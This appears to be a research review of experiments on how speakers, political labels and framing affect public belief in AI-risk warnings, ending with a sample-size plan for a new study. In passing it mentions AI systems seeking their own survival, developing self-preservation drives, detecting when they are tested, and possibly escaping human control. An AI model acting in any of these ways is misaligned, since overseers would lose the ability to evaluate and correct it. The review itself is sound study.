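The incident may also have worked because it was a good story. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* describes a study that compared several accounts of harm from AI, most of them from news reports. The account that participants found most compelling was hypothetical and featured an identifiable victim of an AI-designed nerve agent. Engagious concluded that a script needs a real example to make catastrophe plausible, but a vivid invented one might have worked just as well.

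Engagious does not name a sponsor, but the client probably wanted stricter rules, since the firm presents its main finding as a "compelling narrative in support of safety guardrails". The firm also tested an opposing, optimistic script and judged its arguments weak, though someone who believed them might have written a better script.

In July, participants supported six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included government testing of AI systems, a "kill switch" for emergencies and tighter controls on chip exports. Conservatives preferred specific measures like these to "more regulation" in general. Their doubts about the executives' warning therefore did not stop them from supporting rules that would address the danger it described.

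### When the source seems to favour the other party

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested a political label properly, but the speaker was a chatbot and the subject was economic policy rather than AI risk. They recruited 2,144 Americans in December 2025 and January 2026. Each held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. ChatGPT, instructed not to make up evidence, then tried to change each participant's mind over three exchanges.

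Before the conversation, the researchers randomly divided participants into four groups of about 536. The first group read nothing. The second read that AI systems may be biased, but not in which direction. The third read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed, so Republicans read about progressive websites and Democrats about conservative ones.

The fourth group read the same warning and also learned about Altman's politics. Republicans read that he had once compared Trump to Hitler and donated $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden, and they saw a photograph of him with Nancy Pelosi. Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund, and saw him at the White House with Trump. These details were all true, so facts alone are enough to associate the same executive with either party.

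Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 among people who read nothing beforehand, by 0.93 among those who read a warning about the training data, and by 0.86 among those whose warning also covered Altman. The two warnings therefore reduced persuasion by 23% and 28%, with a 95% confidence interval of 16% to 40% for the larger figure. With no warning, 34.4% of people completely reversed their view, compared with 22.1% of those who read the strongest warning.

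The general warning about bias made no measurable difference. People evidently resisted because they thought the source favoured their opponents, not just because they thought it might be wrong. The facts about Altman added only five percentage points, which could be chance.

In the conversations, people who had read the strongest warning wrote more and argued more, and showed little sign of ignoring the chatbot. This suggests that people may still listen to a speaker with an unwelcome label, but that the label leads them to look for objections.

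This experiment is only an analogy for the disputes about AI risk, because it tested a chatbot correcting a mistake about rent control, not a person warning about AI. Participants already held the opinion that the chatbot was attacking, while many people have no settled view on whether a model might escape human control. The warning about the chatbot came from a neutral-sounding text, whereas Republicans heard a president many of them admire call Anthropic "woke", which could make that label more powerful. The researchers also note that they tested one short conversation with one family of models.

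The experiment found no significant difference between Republicans and Democrats in how much the labels affected them. This is weak evidence that the two groups respond alike, because an experiment of this size, with roughly equal numbers from each party, could reliably detect a party difference only if it was larger than the label's average effect.

Even with the strongest label, ChatGPT kept 72% of its effect. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity for catastrophe by a quarter-point. If a label weakened that effect by the same 28%, the increase would shrink by only 0.07 points, and researchers would need thousands of people in each group to detect the difference.

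*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tests something closer to the commercial-motive charge. Its participants also talked with a chatbot that was trying to change their views, and some, chosen at random, first read a general warning. In the second study, another group read the warning and information about the chatbot's specific motives. The researchers concluded that a brief intervention helps people resist persuasion. But they knew the chatbot's motives because they had set it up. A critic who says that Amodei warns of danger to sell Claude is guessing at his motive, and the guess might reduce belief in the warning just as much if it were wrong.

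### Scientists, journalists and quotations without names

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to five groups. Four groups read a short text from either a scientist or a journalist that described AI's effect on the environment as either positive or negative. The fifth read nothing. Everyone then rated AI's environmental impact from −100 to 100.

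| Message | Change in rating, from a scientist | Change in rating, from a journalist |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps the environment | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI harms the environment | −28.4 | −30.4 |

The changes are relative to the group that read nothing, whose average rating was 8.5. The content of the message moved opinion by 20 to 30 points, while the messenger made a difference of about two points at most. The messenger had a significant effect on only one of the many outcomes the researchers measured, the preference for an AI-enabled fridge. With that many comparisons, one such result could easily be due to chance. Brodeur and colleagues also cite an earlier study of home heating in which four kinds of messenger made no difference but the content did.

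The negative message was only about energy and emissions, but it also made people 10.5 points more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity in general. Worry about one kind of harm can evidently spread to others, which makes it harder to tell what people mean when they say they fear AI.

These results offer little reassurance about the disputes over AI risk, because the speakers in those disputes are unlike the scientists and journalists in the experiment. The journalist was reporting scientists' findings, so both messages had scientific backing, and nobody had told participants that either messenger belonged to a political camp or had something to sell. The experiment shows that two respectable messengers can be about equally persuasive, but it has little bearing on what happens when a president attacks one of them.

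People might find chief executives harder to believe than other speakers. CARMA, a firm that analyses media coverage, found that chief executives made up almost half of the commentators on AI and were among the least trusted sources on it, while academics were the most trusted. But CARMA did not test whether people disbelieved particular claims the executives made.

Researchers can also withhold the speaker's name. In the Institute for Family Studies' *The artificial politics of artificial intelligence*, American voters read public figures' statements about AI in random order, without the names. One was Marc Andreessen's claim that AI may be the best thing civilisation has ever created and that developing it is a moral obligation. Of those voters, 32% agreed and 31% disagreed. If a random half of the voters had seen Andreessen's name, the difference in agreement between the two halves would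 have measured how much his reputation helps or hurts the claim.

### Extinction compared with other dangers

A warning can also fail because of its subject. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages with 1,063 Americans in October 2025, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each participant answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. The researchers then calculated how strongly participants preferred each message to the others.

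Jobs ranked first among the themes, children second, and existential risk last. It was the worst or second-worst theme in most of the groups examined. Messages about weapons appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents, so some catastrophic risks do interest conservatives. For jobs and children, a plain statement of the risk worked better than an appeal to consensus. That fits the July dial tests, in which the opinions of important people failed to persuade conservatives.

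This method forces people to rank something last, so a low rank does not necessarily mean disbelief. Someone who thinks AI may well kill everyone could still choose a message about her children's safety as more compelling. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, and their co-authors work for a campaign agency and a policy centre. They wanted to know how to mobilise the public, and they think the danger of extinction is real.

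*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a similar result from Britain. In March 2026 Social Change Lab, which studies social movements, ran a randomised trial in which 3,467 adults read about different harms from AI. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. These scores rank the harms and are not the percentages of people who would act. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

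Warnings about jobs did much worse in the British trial than in the American test. The two studies measured different things, and the essay suggests that people can worry about a harm without acting on it. Warnings about extinction did badly in both. Neither study attached a hostile label to the message, so being called doomers can't explain all of advocates' difficulty in mobilising people.

A warning about extinction can still change belief. Hoes and Gilardi tested whether such warnings distract people from present harms, and they kept the source constant. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that participants would respond to the content and not to a publication's politics. The experiments ran in February, May and June 2024, with 3,000, 3,000 and 4,800 participants. They measured the effect of the headlines before the White House attacked the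 people behind the warnings, and in a setting where nobody questioned the source.

In the first experiment, headlines about extinction also raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause immediate harm by 0.18 points on a five-point scale, whereas a distraction effect would have lowered them. In the third experiment, the increase was 0.12 points and was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. The correction matters because the researchers had registered 69 hypotheses, and even if all of them were false, three or four would be likely to look significant at the usual 5% level.

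The names of the causes also affect how much people like them. In pilot studies, Rethink Priorities asked about 2,100 American adults how much they liked several ideas. A third saw only a term such as "effective altruism", a third only a description, and a third both. For most of the ideas, people liked the term alone less than the description, mainly because more of them gave a neutral answer to words they did not understand. In a separate study of about 1,200 British adults, people liked "AI safety" slightly more than "effective altruism", and "longtermism" much less than either. These studies measured how much people liked an idea, not whether they believed what its supporters said.

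### Why AI researchers disagree

AI researchers can judge a warning by more than the speaker's name, but they too disagree widely about extinction. Severin Field surveyed 111 experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that their opinions formed two clusters. Experts in one cluster thought of AI as a tool that people can control and always turn off. Those in the other expected advanced AI to act as an agent and develop a drive to preserve itself.

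Field suggests that many sceptics have not encountered the arguments. For example, 63% of the experts knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that an AI system will tend to seek certain things, such as its own survival, because they help with almost any goal. Among experts with a good or fairly good knowledge of "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising systems more capable than people, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others.

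However, the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and believing that catastrophic risks are overstated was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers. An expert's job seems to predict the answers better. On a scale where 5 means strong agreement that the risks are overstated, safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. Those averages imply a correlation of roughly −0.4 between working in safety and agreeing.

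In Field's survey, belonging to the safety community predicted an expert's opinion better than knowing its vocabulary did. But that estimate rests on about ten safety researchers at most. Field recruited most of them through the Cambridge fellowship that also funded the survey, and only about a tenth of the people he emailed replied. The survey also doesn't show whether the worry came before the job. A researcher may take a job in safety because she is worried and learn the terms there, or she may pick up both the worry and the terms from her colleagues. Field could help distinguish these explanations by checking whether familiarity with the terms still predicts concern among academics alone.

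He also randomly assigned each expert one of four readings. Three were warnings about technology, including one by Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook, and a dramatic forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article that did not mention extinction. None of the readings changed the experts' opinions significantly. Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, about 22 per reading, so the experiment could reliably detect only a very large effect. The experts rated Russell's piece the most convincing, but the readings differed in both author and argument, so it is unclear whether his reputation helped.

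People new to the subject may be easier to persuade. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a talk and two-sided discussion at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The 89 people who answered both surveys gave a median probability of 50% for extinction or severe loss of human power beforehand and 70% afterwards. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. None of the self-described experts raised their estimate, and 20% lowered it.

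One would expect that pattern if unfamiliarity explains some scepticism, since newcomers had the most to learn. But experts may also resist because they have already committed to a position. The audience had chosen to attend, 93% already thought the risk should be a global priority, and there was no comparison group that missed the talk. The organisers also could not separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of the people making them.

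### The missing experiment

The missing experiment would give everyone the same technical claim and change only the speaker. One suitable claim is that AI models can tell when someone is testing them, which Jacob Coxon made when he left Anthropic. Outsiders can check it, and it says nothing about extinction. A computer would decide at random which speaker each participant reads about:

- an AI safety group that effective altruists fund
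- the chief executive of a company that builds AI models
- an engineer who has just resigned from such a company and given up shares
- a university scientist with no ties to AI companies or campaign groups

Participants would first say whether they think the claim is true, and then how much they trust the speaker, because a question about trust would draw attention to the label. The researchers could also measure action by letting participants give away money. In the registered trial *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, which ran from August to November 2026, participants divided $100 among four organisations. But that trial varied which part of their own identity participants thought about, not who was speaking.

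A fifth group could answer the question about the claim without hearing anyone make it. This would help show whether the claim persuades people at all, since a label can't make a claim less persuasive if it persuades nobody. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) similarly includes a "Doomsday" set of articles to check whether a single reading session can change opinions.

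The experiment would have to be large. Suppose 50% of people believe the scientist, and the researchers want to be able to detect a five-point difference for another speaker. With n people in each version, chance alone gives the difference between two percentages a standard error of √(0.5/n). A two-sided test at the 5% level requires an observed difference of at least 1.96 standard errors. For the test to succeed 80% of the time, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. Setting 0.05 equal to 2.8 × √(0.5/n) gives

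n = 0.5 × (2.8 ÷ 0.05)² = 1,568,

or about 1,570 people for each version. With groups of 536, the size that DiGiuseppe and Robison used, a yes-or-no question would reliably detect only differences of about 8.6 points or more.

Finding out whether a label affects the parties differently takes four times as many people. Suppose that crediting the claim to effective altruists lowers belief by seven points among Republicans and by two among Democrats. The five-point difference between those effects depends on four percentages, each of which comes from only half of the people in a version. Its standard error is √(2/n), so

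n = 2 × (2.8 ÷ 0.05)² = 6,272,

or about 6,270 people for each version, half from each party. Independents would be extra.

| What the researchers want to detect | People per version | Total for four versions |
|---|---|---|
| A five-point difference between two speakers | 1,570 | 6,270 |
| The same, allowing for three comparisons with the scientist | 2,090 | 8,370 |
| A five-point difference between the parties in a label's effect | 6,270 | 25,090 |

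The middle row divides the 5% threshold by three because making three comparisons increases the chance of a false positive.

The experiment would be affordable. In a funding request, Social Change Lab's *How to mobilize people on AI risk* budgeted $13,175 to recruit about 1,600 people for studies in the United States and Britain. That is roughly $4 a person if the 1,600 is for each country, or $8 if it is for both together. At those prices, recruiting participants would cost $26,000 to $52,000 for the simplest version of the experiment and $103,000 to $207,000 for the comparison between parties. The largest of these sums is less than 1% of what AI-related political committees spent on candidates in 2026.

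The effective altruist version is the hardest to design because very few Americans know what the movement is. If the text gives only the name, most participants won't recognise it, and the experiment will measure their reaction to two unfamiliar words. If the text explains the name, the explanation may influence them more than the name does. The researchers could randomly give some people a friendly description and others a hostile one, such as the White House's line about preferring "shrimp over families". They could also tell only half of those who read the hostile description that Trump's officials had used it. Comparing the two halves would separate the effect of the insult from the effect of attributing it to the officials.

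Participants can't check the claim, so a lower score for the company chief would not prove that they were biased. To find out whether people use labels as a substitute for evidence, the researchers could also give a random half of participants the results of an independent test. If the five-point difference between two speakers disappeared among people who saw the results, the label would have mattered only to people who lacked that evidence. Detecting that change would again take about 6,270 people for each speaker.
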